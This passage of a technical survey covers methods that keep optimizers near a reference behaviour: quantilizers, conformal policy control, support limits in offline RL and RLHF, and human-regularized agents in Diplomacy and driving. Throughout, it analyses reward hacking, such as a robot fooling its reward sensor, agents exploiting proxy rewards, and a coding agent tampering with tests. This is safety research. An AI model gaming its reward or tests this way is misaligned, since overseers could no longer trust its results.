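Caps on individual steps multiply over a sequence, so if each of ten steps may become twice as likely, the whole sequence may become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. Suppose tampering takes ten steps, and the reference policy takes each step half the time once it has taken the previous ones. The reference then completes the sequence once in 1,024 tries on average, while a policy that obeys a cap of 2 at every step can complete it every time. Taylor acknowledges this problem in a paper that, according to MIRI, shows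 that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Designers can cap the whole task instead, in which case a cap of 2 allows the sequence at most once in 512 tries. But this makes it very hard to improve performance on long tasks. If a job has a hundred independent parts and the reference gets each one right 90% of the time, it does the whole job flawlessly about once in 38,000 attempts. A cap of 10 on the whole job allows flawless work at most once in 3,800 attempts. A cap of 10/9 on each part would allow it every time, but would also let any other sequence, including harmful ones, become up to 38,000 times likelier.

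Vanessa Kosoy tried to escape this dilemma by adding the assumption that the costs of different steps are independent. On that assumption, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends quantilization to Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential decisions. It also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the resulting policy, so quantilizing is not much harder than ordinary optimization. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a trader who might lose money on each trade separately. It fails for the ten-step tampering, where each step is harmless but the combination does harm, and a strong optimizer would be likely to find cases like this.

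Another problem is that a quantilizer bounds only expected cost, so the top fraction it samples from can still include a ruinous act. An agent that makes 1,000 repairs a day would tamper about once in ten days under the reference and up to once a day under a cap of 10. If a single instance is fatal, the disaster could come up to ten times sooner. A defender of quantilizers can answer that designers should ban the disasters they can name, and that for the rest, the only way to get a lower bound is to move closer to the reference. I think this is correct, but it means that a quantilizer is safe against catastrophe only if the reference is already extremely safe. For a harm that must not happen more than once in a billion decisions, a cap of 1,000 requires a reference that does it at most once in a trillion, which nobody can verify by watching people work.

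A cap tight enough to be reassuring may also provide little benefit. If the reference policy does something useful only once in a billion tries, a system under any modest cap will almost never do it. Taylor suggested a partial remedy, which MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization. It would require low impact only within a restricted domain and allow large effects elsewhere. Someone then has to define that domain, which brings back part of the work of writing a hard list.

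Someone must also specify the reference distribution, and MIRI says that quantilization depends strongly on how this is done. The proof holds for any distribution, including a terrible one, and guarantees only that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the reference.

### Corrupt rewards and human demonstrations

A quantilizer's reference can treat every state of the world alike instead of modelling people, as in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The paper studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If the errors can take any form, every agent's worst-case regret, meaning the true reward lost compared with an agent that knows everything, is at least half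 of the largest possible.

They therefore assumed that only a limited number of states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common (for instance, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1). Even then, an agent that maximizes observed reward can miss almost all of the available true reward, because the corrupt state may be the one with the highest observed reward. An agent that tries to correct for the corruption by Bayesian reasoning can fail as badly.

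Their quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt and the threshold is 0.968. By assumption, at least 32 states exceed the threshold, so the chance of picking the corrupt one is at most about 3%, and any other choice gives a reward of at least 0.968. The average loss per step is therefore at most about 0.06. The general bound is 1 − (1 − √f)², where f is the fraction of corrupt states. It rises to 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt and to 0.53 when 10% are, so the method depends on corruption being rare compared with good options.

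Everitt and colleagues also showed that not every kind of randomness gives this protection. In their example, one action leads to a good state and the many others lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. A soft-max policy, which chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. This policy is the KL-penalized optimum when the reference is uniform over actions. The quantilizing agent chooses between the two states and ends up in each half the time. A quantilizer over actions would have done no better than the soft-max policy, because almost all actions lead to the corrupt state. The protection came from randomizing over states, since a reference that counts one exploit as many separate entries makes that exploit look common.

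Carey tested quantilizers on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks, each with a proxy in place of the true reward:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. The reinforcement learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The agent leaned forward and fell over.
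- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The agent trapped the ball, which bounced there indefinitely.

The demonstrations consisted of 901, 3,835 and 380 episodes of human play for the three tasks. Carey ranked the episodes by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. In all three tasks, the quantilizers got more true reward than the agents trained on the proxy. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01, or roughly the top 38 episodes, also did substantially better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, while larger fractions gave no substantial improvement over imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

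Theory favoured Video Pinball, the only one of the three tasks where the hidden part of the reward is never positive, but the experimental results did not match this prediction. Carey suggests two possible reasons. The quantilizer has access to only a sample of the reference's behaviour, and the trained network only approximates the distribution it should copy. The cap applies to the exact quantilizer, but a network trained on a few dozen episodes may do things that none of the players did. The results support quantilizing over maximizing a bad proxy, but they give much weaker support for quantilizing over imitation, and the tasks were small.

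### Choosing the cap from a stated risk

So far the size of the cap has been a guess. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) choose it from data. The user states a tolerable risk, such as a 5% chance of breaking a constraint, and gets a cap that keeps the risk within that limit. The researchers object that the usual methods require a penalty weight or a divergence budget, so the user has to find out by trial and error what risk a given setting produces. Their method needs a safe policy whose risk is already within the tolerance, an optimized policy trained in any way, and a loss with a known maximum, such as 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise. It has four steps.

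1. Run the safe policy and record what it did and whether each action broke the constraint. These records are the calibration data.
2. For a candidate threshold κ, define a clipped policy whose probabilities are proportional to min(π_new, κ · π_safe), where π_new is the optimized policy. A small κ gives nearly the safe policy, and a large κ gives nearly the optimized one.
3. Estimate the clipped policy's risk without running it. Weight each record by how much likelier the action is under the clipped policy than under the policies that produced the data. Then add one imaginary record with the largest weight the next action could have, and assume that it incurs the maximum loss. Start from the smallest κ and keep raising it until the estimate exceeds the tolerance, and use the last value that passed.
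4. Sample from the clipped policy by rejection. Draw an action from the optimized policy and accept it with probability min(1, κ · π_safe / π_new), drawing again after each refusal. When κ is small, it is more efficient to draw from the safe policy and accept with probability min(π_new / π_safe, κ)/κ.

The search runs upward from the safe end because risk may not rise steadily with κ. Picking the most aggressive policy whose estimated risk looked safe would favour policies whose risk the data understated. In the exact version of the method, the expected loss is at most the tolerance plus a term that depends on how much the chosen κ would change if one record were different. But computing the weights exactly is intractable, so the implementation estimates them.

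The threshold κ does not cap the final ratio, because rescaling restores the probability that clipping removes. For example, the coding agent trained with a KL penalty and an extra reward of 1.5 tampers 99.9% of the time and writes an honest fix only 0.09% of the time. Clipping at κ = 10 cuts the probability of tampering to 0.1%, but this is still slightly more than the probability of an honest fix, so after rescaling the agent tampers 52% of the time. The calibration is meant to catch this, since it computes the weights from the rescaled probabilities. The example also shows why it matters that the optimized policy still gives some probability to good behaviour, which rescaling can then increase.

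Because the method counts the imaginary record as a violation, that record's share of the total weight limits how small a risk the method can certify. With 1,000 records of average weight 1 and a largest possible weight of 10, the share is about 1%, so a tolerance below 1% would need a smaller κ or more records. The method works for ordinary error rates, but certifying a one-in-a-million risk of disaster with the same weights would take about ten million records.

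In one of their three main experiments, Prinster and colleagues split medical answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo into separate claims and removed those with low confidence scores. Over 25 random splits of the data, the share of false claims among those kept stayed at or below the target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. The experiment tested the underlying statistics and did not involve clipping a policy.

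In the second experiment, a learner chose which data points to label next from three datasets (robot arms, aerofoil noise and healthcare use) while avoiding points marked infeasible. With a tolerance of 0.2, the violation rate stayed at the target while prediction error fell. In some cases the final error was lower than without any control.

The third trained a language model of 14 million parameters to propose sequences of 32 symbols, on a synthetic test modelled on biological molecule design. Without control, more than 80% of the proposals were soon infeasible. The cap kept this rate to the chosen tolerance, and with tolerances above 0.6 the controlled versions slightly outperformed the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer tests. A tolerance of 0.6 means that three proposals in five may be infeasible. That is fine when a bad proposal only wastes a test, but the experiment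 provides little evidence about settings where a violation hurts someone.

The guarantee holds on average over situations and draws of the calibration data, so it does not cover any particular situation. It also assumes a stationary environment, meaning that the mix of situations the agent meets stays as it was when the safe policy ran. If the mix drifts, the user has to recalibrate or accept some excess risk. The agent itself can cause this drift. For example, a coding agent that rewrites a project changes the code it will have to repair next week, but the safe policy's records describe the old code.

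## Support limits in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, without trying any new actions. It suits fields such as driving and medicine, where records are plentiful and experiments by a half-trained policy are dangerous. Each record (s, a, r, s′) contains a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation. The reference policy is the behaviour policy, π_β, meaning whatever produced the records. It may be one careful driver, thousands of drivers of all kinds, or a program that acts at random.

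### Errors about actions that nobody recorded

Many offline methods learn a Q-function, where Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward of taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards. Standard Q-learning moves each estimate toward a target,

r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′),

where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum runs over every action available in the next situation, including those that appear in no record. The Q-function is a neural network, so it produces a number for them too, and nothing in the data corrects that number. Researchers call the resulting mistakes extrapolation errors.

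Taking the maximum of several value estimates turns random errors into a systematic overestimate. Suppose eight unrecorded actions are all worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the eight averages about 0.71. The policy picks that action, and the error raises the targets for the situations that lead up to it. An online learner would lower the estimate after trying the action and getting nothing, but an offline learner can't try it.

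Overestimation in offline reinforcement learning follows the same pattern as reward hacking, even when the reward is correct. The Q-function is a proxy that tracks the true values on recorded behaviour, and the optimizer finds the places where it is too high. In *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) observed this as they gradually loosened the limits on their method. The learned values rose, and in some runs grew without bound, while actual performance first improved and then fell.

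### Density, support, sample and neighbourhood constraints

Offline methods therefore limit which actions the policy or the target may use. Mao and colleagues sort the existing limits into three kinds and add a fourth, the neighbourhood constraint. All but the density constraint replace the maximum over all actions with a maximum over a permitted set C(s).

| Constraint | Rule | Methods |
|---|---|---|
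| Density | D(π, π_β) ≤ ε, where D is a divergence such as KL | BRAC, TD3+BC, conservative Q-learning |
| Support | C(s) contains the actions whose probability under π_β in s is above ε | BCQ, BEAR, SPOT |
| Sample | C(s) contains only the actions recorded in s | IQL |
| Neighbourhood | C(s) contains the actions within distance ε of an action recorded in s | ANQ |

The symbol ε stands for a divergence in the density constraint, a probability in the support constraint and a distance in the neighbourhood constraint. A sample constraint avoids extrapolation altogether, but when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the dataset may hold only one action for a given situation, which leaves the learner no alternatives. The neighbourhood constraint lets the learner adjust recorded actions a little. ANQ, which Mao and colleagues built on the neighbourhood constraint, allows larger adjustments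 to actions that turned out badly and smaller ones to actions that turned out well.

BCQ (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) fits a generative model to the recorded actions, samples candidates from it, adjusts them slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Apart from the adjustment, this is best-of-N sampling with a learned score. BEAR (Kumar et al., 2019) tries to keep the policy within the support of the data by limiting the distance, estimated from samples, between the policy's action distribution and that of the recorded actions.

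Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and other colleagues published in 2020, changes the value estimates instead. It lowers them for actions that the current policy favours and raises them for recorded actions. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, write the result of one update as

Q(s, a) = target − α · ( π(a | s) / π_β(a | s) − 1 ),

where α sets the strength. A KL penalty uses the logarithm of this ratio, whereas CQL uses the ratio itself. An action that has become a thousand times likelier loses 999α, which is 111 times the loss for one that has become ten times likelier. Under a KL penalty, the charge per use would only triple. CQL is therefore very hard on rare actions, and it is a density method because any departure from the recorded frequencies changes the estimates.

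### One good action in mostly poor data

Suppose a driver is waiting to join a highway. In 2% of the records the driver merges promptly, which is worth 1, and in the other 98% the driver stops and waits, which is worth 0. Nobody in the data reversed down the ramp, but a neural model of the drivers still gives reversing a probability of one in a million, and the Q-function wrongly values it at 2.5. The table compares a support limit with a 1% threshold to KL penalties of different strengths, calculated with the exponential formula from earlier.

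| Limit | Prompt merge | Waiting | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 13.1% | 86.9% | 0.01% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.19 | 72.0% | 18.3% | 9.7% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.6% | almost 0 | 99.4% |
| Support limit, threshold 1% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A strong KL penalty keeps the policy close to the common, poor action, and a weak one lets the policy reverse because the value of reversing is overestimated. No value of β raises the probability of the prompt merge much above 72%. The support limit excludes reversing however high its estimated value, and then ignores how common the remaining actions are. A cap on the probability ratio does nearly as well if it happens to be 50, but a cap of 10 allows the prompt merge only 20% of the time.

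The same constraint strength also has to work in every situation. Singh and colleagues note that almost all drivers do the same thing at a red light but vary a great deal when merging onto a highway. They built a maze with narrow hallways, where nearly all the recorded actions pointed toward the goal, and wide rooms, where many did not. CQL and another density method got stuck in the rooms because they copied the aimless behaviour there. With weaker constraints, they hit the walls in the hallways. Reweighting the data so that CQL approximated a support limit led to an 80% success rate.

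They also proved that when the divergence from the data varies a lot between situations, a density constraint may allow little safe improvement over the recorded behaviour, even at the best strength. They concede that the data in D4RL, the standard benchmark for offline methods, do not vary in this way, which may explain why density methods have often beaten support methods there.

Mao and colleagues prove that if the KL divergence between a policy and the behaviour policy is at most 2ε in each state, the policy's return can exceed the behaviour policy's by no more than 2R√ε/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward per step. The bound shows that poor data limit a density method, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99 it equals 20,000R√ε, while no policy can earn more than 100R, so the bound matters only when the KL limit 2ε is below 0.00005 nats.

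Some methods presented as support limits still depend on how frequent an action is. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested two methods on a grid where only one path leads to the goal and any wrong step ends the episode. The behaviour policy became less likely to take the right step as it neared the goal. BRAC, a density method, copied this decline. SPOT, which is meant to limit only support, did well at first and then broke down, because its penalty, −ln π_β(a | s), keeps growing as an action gets rarer. Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant penalty for actions outside the support and no penalty for actions inside it.

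Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, put the main kinds of limit into one formula. Their optimal policy is

π*(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a)/α ) · π_β(a | s)^(λ/α),

where α is now the weight on randomness in the policy. Setting λ = α gives the KL-penalized optimum. A very large λ gives something close to imitation, and λ = 0 removes the recorded frequencies altogether and leaves a support limit, provided that actions of probability zero stay excluded.

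### Why a support limit needs a threshold

The support limit is the soft form closest to a hard list. An action is either in the set or not, and a high estimated reward can't make up for being excluded. But the boundary comes from a statistical model of the data, and a neural model normally gives every action some probability. Defining the support as every action with a probability above zero would therefore normally allow everything, including reversing down the ramp.

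Someone has to choose a threshold below the model's probability for the rarest good action and above its probability for any nonsense action. In the highway example, anything between one in a million and 2% works, while a threshold of 3% would allow only waiting. If the model gives some nonsense action a higher probability than a rare good action, no threshold works.

The density model's accuracy matters most near the edge of the data's support. Gao and colleagues note that their fixed penalty switches on or off abruptly at a threshold, so a small error in the estimated probability can change the whole penalty. They estimated the data's probabilities with a diffusion model, which can represent complicated distributions, and smoothed the threshold to make training possible. Han and colleagues compared two density models and found that one did much worse on two walking-robot datasets. When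 they added random noise to recorded actions, that model still gave many of the altered actions too high a likelihood, which weakened the constraint where it should have been strongest.

A threshold on single actions also ignores how penalties add up over a sequence. The four-step test tampering that received a KL penalty of 9.2 nats receives no penalty under a support threshold of 1% per step, because the reference policy takes each step one time in ten.

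### Newer methods and their scores

D4RL scales its scores so that a random policy gets roughly 0 and an expert roughly 100. Mao and colleagues report total scores over 15 datasets of simulated running and hopping robots, and over six AntMaze datasets, in which a four-legged robot must combine pieces of recorded routes to cross a maze.

| Method | Constraint | Locomotion (15 datasets) | AntMaze (6 datasets) |
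|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR | Support | 581.7 | 142.0 |
| BCQ | Support | 968.0 | 142.8 |
| CQL | Density | 1010.2 | 218.0 |
| IQL | Sample | 1033.1 | 392.4 |
| SPOT | Support | 1139.9 | 359.6 |
| ANQ | Neighbourhood | 1194.5 | 441.6 |

The support methods have both the lowest and the second-highest locomotion scores, so how a method enforces the limit matters at least as much as the kind of limit. Mao and colleagues also mixed expert data with data from a random policy, and ANQ's lead over CQL, IQL and SPOT generally grew as the share of expert data fell. They attribute SPOT's difficulty to having to model such a mixture, which ANQ avoids because it needs no model of the behaviour policy.

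Han and colleagues' method adjusts λ during training. It scored 802.7 on nine locomotion datasets, against 773.0 for SPOT and 698.4 for CQL. On NeoRL2, a benchmark with delays and disturbances like those in industry and medicine, it totalled 512.2 over seven datasets, against 448.6 for the best rival and 426.2 for the recorded behaviour. λ typically rose early in training and then declined. Han and colleagues explain that the value estimates are least reliable at the start, when staying close to common behaviour helps most, and that the limit can loosen as the estimates improve.

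Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) build the support limit into the policy itself in *LASER*. They train a generative model, the decoder, to turn any point in a ball into an action like the recorded ones, then train a policy that chooses only points in the ball. They tested it on 40 settings from OGBench, a benchmark of robot movement and manipulation, with the same method-specific hyperparameters throughout. It reached at least 95% of the best method's success rate in 34 of them.

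Limiting a policy to the support was not enough in a simple test where agents had to get around a wall to reach a target. The Q-function had a false peak among the permitted actions, the policy converged to it, and the agents got stuck at the wall. Adding a reward for randomness fixed this. That reward is equivalent to a KL penalty toward the uniform distribution over the ball, so the successful version has a hard boundary with a soft penalty inside it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the decoder can produce actions outside the support and that the data may contain unsafe actions.

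### Training on the wrong reward

Some of the success of offline methods depends little on the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true reward multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks. Many of the agents did better than the behaviour recorded in the data, and a few did better than agents trained on the true reward.

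The clearest results come from the hopper, the one-legged robot that Carey also used. An episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. The table gives the average number of steps per episode for ATAC, an algorithm designed to be pessimistic about anything the data do not cover. The labels "random", "medium" and "medium-replay" refer to data from an untrained policy, a half-trained policy, and the varied policies that occur during training.

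| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 22 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Hopper, medium | 457 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 197 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |
| Two-legged walker, random | 20 | 189 | 231 | 150 | 215 |

A hopper trained offline with a negated reward stays upright, even though it would earn more by falling than by running. Li and colleagues attribute this to a survival instinct. A pessimistic algorithm gives very low values to actions that lead out of the data. In their settings for ATAC, an estimated value can be at least twice as negative as the worst total any policy could earn, so leaving the data can look worse than collecting the most negative reward forever. The hopper recordings end when the robot falls, so it has to stay upright to remain within the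 data for long.

They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the constrained problem of maximizing the training reward without leaving the situations and actions that the data cover. Their main theorem adds conditions under which the result is also good by the true reward. Apart from technical assumptions, the data must cover everything that the optimal policy does and must have a positive bias, meaning that, for every wrong reward under consideration, any policy that approximately solves the constrained problem is also nearly optimal under the true reward. The trained policy then earns close to the best true return and seldom leaves the data. Its shortfall in return and its departures from the data both shrink with more pessimism and more data.

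The result depends mostly on the bias condition, which comes close to assuming that only good policies can stay within the data. Data from an optimal policy meet the condition, because a policy can stay within them only by copying the optimal one. Data in which longer episodes are better also tend to meet it, and this pattern is common when recording stops at a failure.

The effect largely disappeared where the bias was missing. Every recorded episode of the simulated cheetah lasts 1,000 steps whether it runs well or badly, and agents trained on wrong rewards there at best roughly matched imitation in most cases. The medium-replay data for the hopper and walker include many different ways to stay upright, and there the wrong rewards generally led to lower scores than the true one. Wider coverage improves the best policy an agent can learn from a correct reward, but it also allows more bad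 behaviour when the reward is wrong. Adding entries to a hard whitelist has the same trade-off.

Pessimism also has to be strong enough. On medium data, CQL kept the walker upright for 991 steps with the true reward, but for only 105 with zero reward and 87 with random reward.

Two choices in the experiments helped the agents trained on wrong rewards. Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism for each dataset and reward by testing the agents against the true reward, which a designer with only a bad reward could not do. They also deleted the steps in which a hopper or walker fell, because the algorithms treat a final situation as one the agent can stay in forever, which would put falling inside the support. The true-reward results in the table also use the edited data. Without the deletion, ATAC lasted only 79 steps on the random hopper data, so much of the improvement there came from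 the deletion.

Deleting bad records may be useful on its own. On 16 datasets from a safety benchmark, Li and colleagues removed every step that had a safety cost and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The results were comparable to those of the best specialized safe-learning method for each task, except on tasks that involved circling, where costs were much higher. In one of these, the normalized cost was 2.79, against 0.69 for the specialized method. A designer who can recognize bad records can therefore narrow the permitted behaviour without listing it explicitly. Conversely, Li and colleagues warn that a social prejudice left in the data may survive even if someone relabels the rewards to discourage it.

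### Support limits for language models

A language model trained against a reward model has a similar problem, since the reward model was trained on a limited set of answers and may overrate others. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen et al., 2025) applies a support limit to this case. Its reference, β(a | s), is the next-token distribution in the reward model's training data. This reference shows where the reward model has training data, whereas the usual KL penalty measures distance from the language model at the start of training.

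Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO), changes the update for the value of each token:

- If β(a | s) > 0, the new value is r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)], the standard update, where a′ comes from the current policy.
- Otherwise the new value is Q_min = r_min/(1 − γ), the return from getting the lowest possible reward forever.

Dai and colleagues prove that repeating this update converges to a single set of values, and that improving the policy against those values leads to the best policy that uses only supported tokens. If the policy stays inside the support, the limit doesn't change the values of supported tokens. KL regularization, by contrast, also penalizes unusual answers that the reward model can score accurately. In practice β comes from a neural network, so the implementation uses a very small threshold instead of zero.

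To check that the support marks where the reward model is reliable, they collected answers produced during training and paired each with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. A larger "gold" model, standing in for human judgement, picked the better answer in each pair. The reward model matched its choice on 75.91% of pairs whose answers used only supported tokens and on 58.10% of pairs with unsupported tokens. Guessing would give 50%. Unsupported answers became more common during training, so the lower figure may partly reflect longer optimization against the reward model as well as unfamiliar text.

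In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, against reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. With BSPO, both the proxy reward and the gold reward kept rising, and the gold reward ended higher than with any of the five alternatives. Under most of the alternatives, the gold reward eventually fell while the proxy rose, as the number of unsupported tokens per answer increased sharply. They also tried several strengths of KL penalty, and the penalized models began to lose gold reward at divergences where BSPO was still improving.

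The support limit protects only against errors outside the support. Within it, the reward model still ranked about a quarter of pairs differently from the gold model, and an optimizer can exploit those errors too. Dai and colleagues add that some prompts may have no supported answer at all, and that human judgements vary more than those of a gold model. Their published algorithm keeps an ordinary KL penalty alongside the support limit. BSPO acts only through training. It kept the number of unsupported tokens low, but it does not stop the finished model from writing one, whereas a hard list would block the token as the model writes.

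## Human behaviour as the reference: Diplomacy and driving

The strongest evidence for staying close to human behaviour comes from tasks in which a policy interacts with people. In these tasks, as in others, a human reference can protect against a flawed reward. It also contains information the reward lacks about what the other players or drivers are likely to do and what they expect in return.

### Conventions that self-play misses

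In self-play, a policy trains against copies of itself and needs no human data. It works very well in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because sound self-play algorithms converge to a strategy that, in a balanced game, does not lose on average against any opponent. This guarantee does not hold when players can gain by cooperating. Many conventions then work equally well among players who share them, and nothing in self-play steers the policy toward the ones people use.

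*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) gives language as the clearest example. Agents that invented their own way of communicating would almost certainly not end up with English, and more training would not help them talk to an English speaker. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) makes the same point about driving. Self-play gives no reason to prefer the left or right side of the road, and a driver who knows that all the other cars are copies of itself may drive much closer to them than human reaction times allow.

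Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players write their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's unit, so winning without allies is very hard. In the "no-press" version, the players cannot talk and have to signal through their moves. DORA, an agent trained by self-play from scratch, became superhuman at a two-player version of the game, but in the full game it played poorly with players other than copies of itself.

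### piKL: search with a penalty for unlikely moves

Imitation alone doesn't solve the problem either, because networks trained to predict human moves in chess, Go and Diplomacy play worse than the people they copy. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, therefore used an imitation policy as the reference for a search. Their Diplomacy method, piKL, goes through these steps:

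1. Train one network on human games to predict players' orders. This is the reference policy, τ. Train another on human games to estimate each player's final score from any position.
2. On each turn, draw up to 30 likely actions for each player from τ, where an action is a complete set of orders for that player's units.
3. Have every player pick one of its candidates at random according to its current probabilities. Use the value network to estimate what each alternative would have scored against the others' picks, and keep a running average Q(a) for each action.
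4. Set each player's probabilities in proportion to exp( (Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ) ), where κ shrinks as the rounds go on. Return to step 3.
5. After many rounds, play according to the average of the policies from all the rounds.

Once κ is close to zero, step 4 gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). This is the KL-penalized optimum from earlier with λ in place of β, so each player maximizes its expected score minus λ · KL(π ‖ τ), given what the others do. With a very large λ, players follow the imitation policy almost exactly, and λ = 0 gives ordinary search.

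Jacob and colleagues measured how often the agent's top choice for each unit matched the human order in 226 held-out games, and its average score over 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than unregularized search and predicted human orders about 6% better.

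In a mixed pool of eight agents, piKL averaged 32.9% of the points and the best unregularized search averaged 31.3%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points on each. This modest gain probably came from predicting the other players better, because piKL applies the penalty for departing from human play to all seven players in the search. A penalty that only restricted the agent should have lowered its score.

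The unregularized searches also chose among 30 candidates drawn from the imitation policy, so they were already roughly limited to orders people give. They still predicted human orders poorly. Limiting an agent to these orders was therefore not enough to make it play like people, because how often people give each order also mattered.

In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used standard tree search, which implicitly applies a similar penalty. The search raised the accuracy of predicting 1900-rated chess players from 53.2% to 54.3% and of predicting Go professionals from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, it improved prediction and also won more than 90% of games against the imitation policy. In chess, search improved predictions most for strong players, which fits the idea that these players plan further ahead than a pure imitator can.

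### Diplodocus against people

Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single λ with a distribution, on the idea that some players follow habit and others calculate. In each round of the search, each player draws its own λ. The agent uses the whole range of values to model everyone, but a low λ to choose its own move. They then used this search in self-play training, with the human reference fixed throughout, and called the resulting agents Diplodocus. Diplodocus-Low trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1.

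They tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was an AI but not which one. An equal share of the points would be 14.3%. The ranks are among the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games.

| Agent | Rank by Elo rating | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% |
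| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% |

Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. Each chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about Diplodocus-Low, which one called "exceptional" and another called "very weak".

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best humans, or even that it is better than BRBot. BRBot was trained to score as much as possible against copies of the imitation policy, with no penalty for departing from that policy itself. It scored about 10 points higher than DORA, compared with 14 points higher for Diplodocus-High. The gap was clearer in a separate test against a pool of other agents, where BRBot scored 18% and the two Diplodocus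 agents scored 28–29%.

The reference hardly restrained Diplodocus's own play. After the first turn, Diplodocus chose its moves with λ = 0.0001. At that setting, an advantage of 0.001 in expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies the odds of choosing an action over the alternative by about 22,000. The human data helped mainly by letting the agent predict how others would play and estimate what a position is worth when people continue the game. Diplodocus is therefore strong evidence that modelling people is useful, but only weak evidence that a soft whitelist can restrain an optimizer.

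However, the human data had to stay in use during training. An agent that started self-play from the human networks but had no continuing penalty for departing from them drifted away from human moves and scored only 15% in the pool.

### Driving with thirty minutes of human data

In driving, the penalty applies to the policy's own behaviour. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained an imitation policy on 30 minutes of human driving, then trained a new policy by self-play with a small penalty for departing from the imitation policy. The reward was 1 for reaching a destination and 0 otherwise, and cars that crashed or left the road disappeared from the scene. The table gives results on 10,000 unseen traffic scenes, first with the new policy driving every car, then with it driving one car among replays of recorded human drivers.

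| Policy | Goal reached, copies | Collisions, copies | Goal reached, recorded people | Collisions, recorded people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
| Plain self-play | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Regularized self-play | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |

Regularization made little difference to how often cars reached their goals when copies of the policy drove every car, but it nearly halved collisions when the policy drove among recorded human drivers. On the 200 training scenes, it also reduced the average distance from the human driver's actual path by about 60%. The paper's headline figures, 93% of goals reached and 3% collisions, come from those training scenes with copies driving every car.

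The reference's flaws partly carried over to the regularized policy. When driving among recorded people, it left the road in 9.3% of cases, against 7.0% for plain self-play, and the off-road rate rose as the penalty got stronger. The recordings were noisy, and replaying the recorded actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time.

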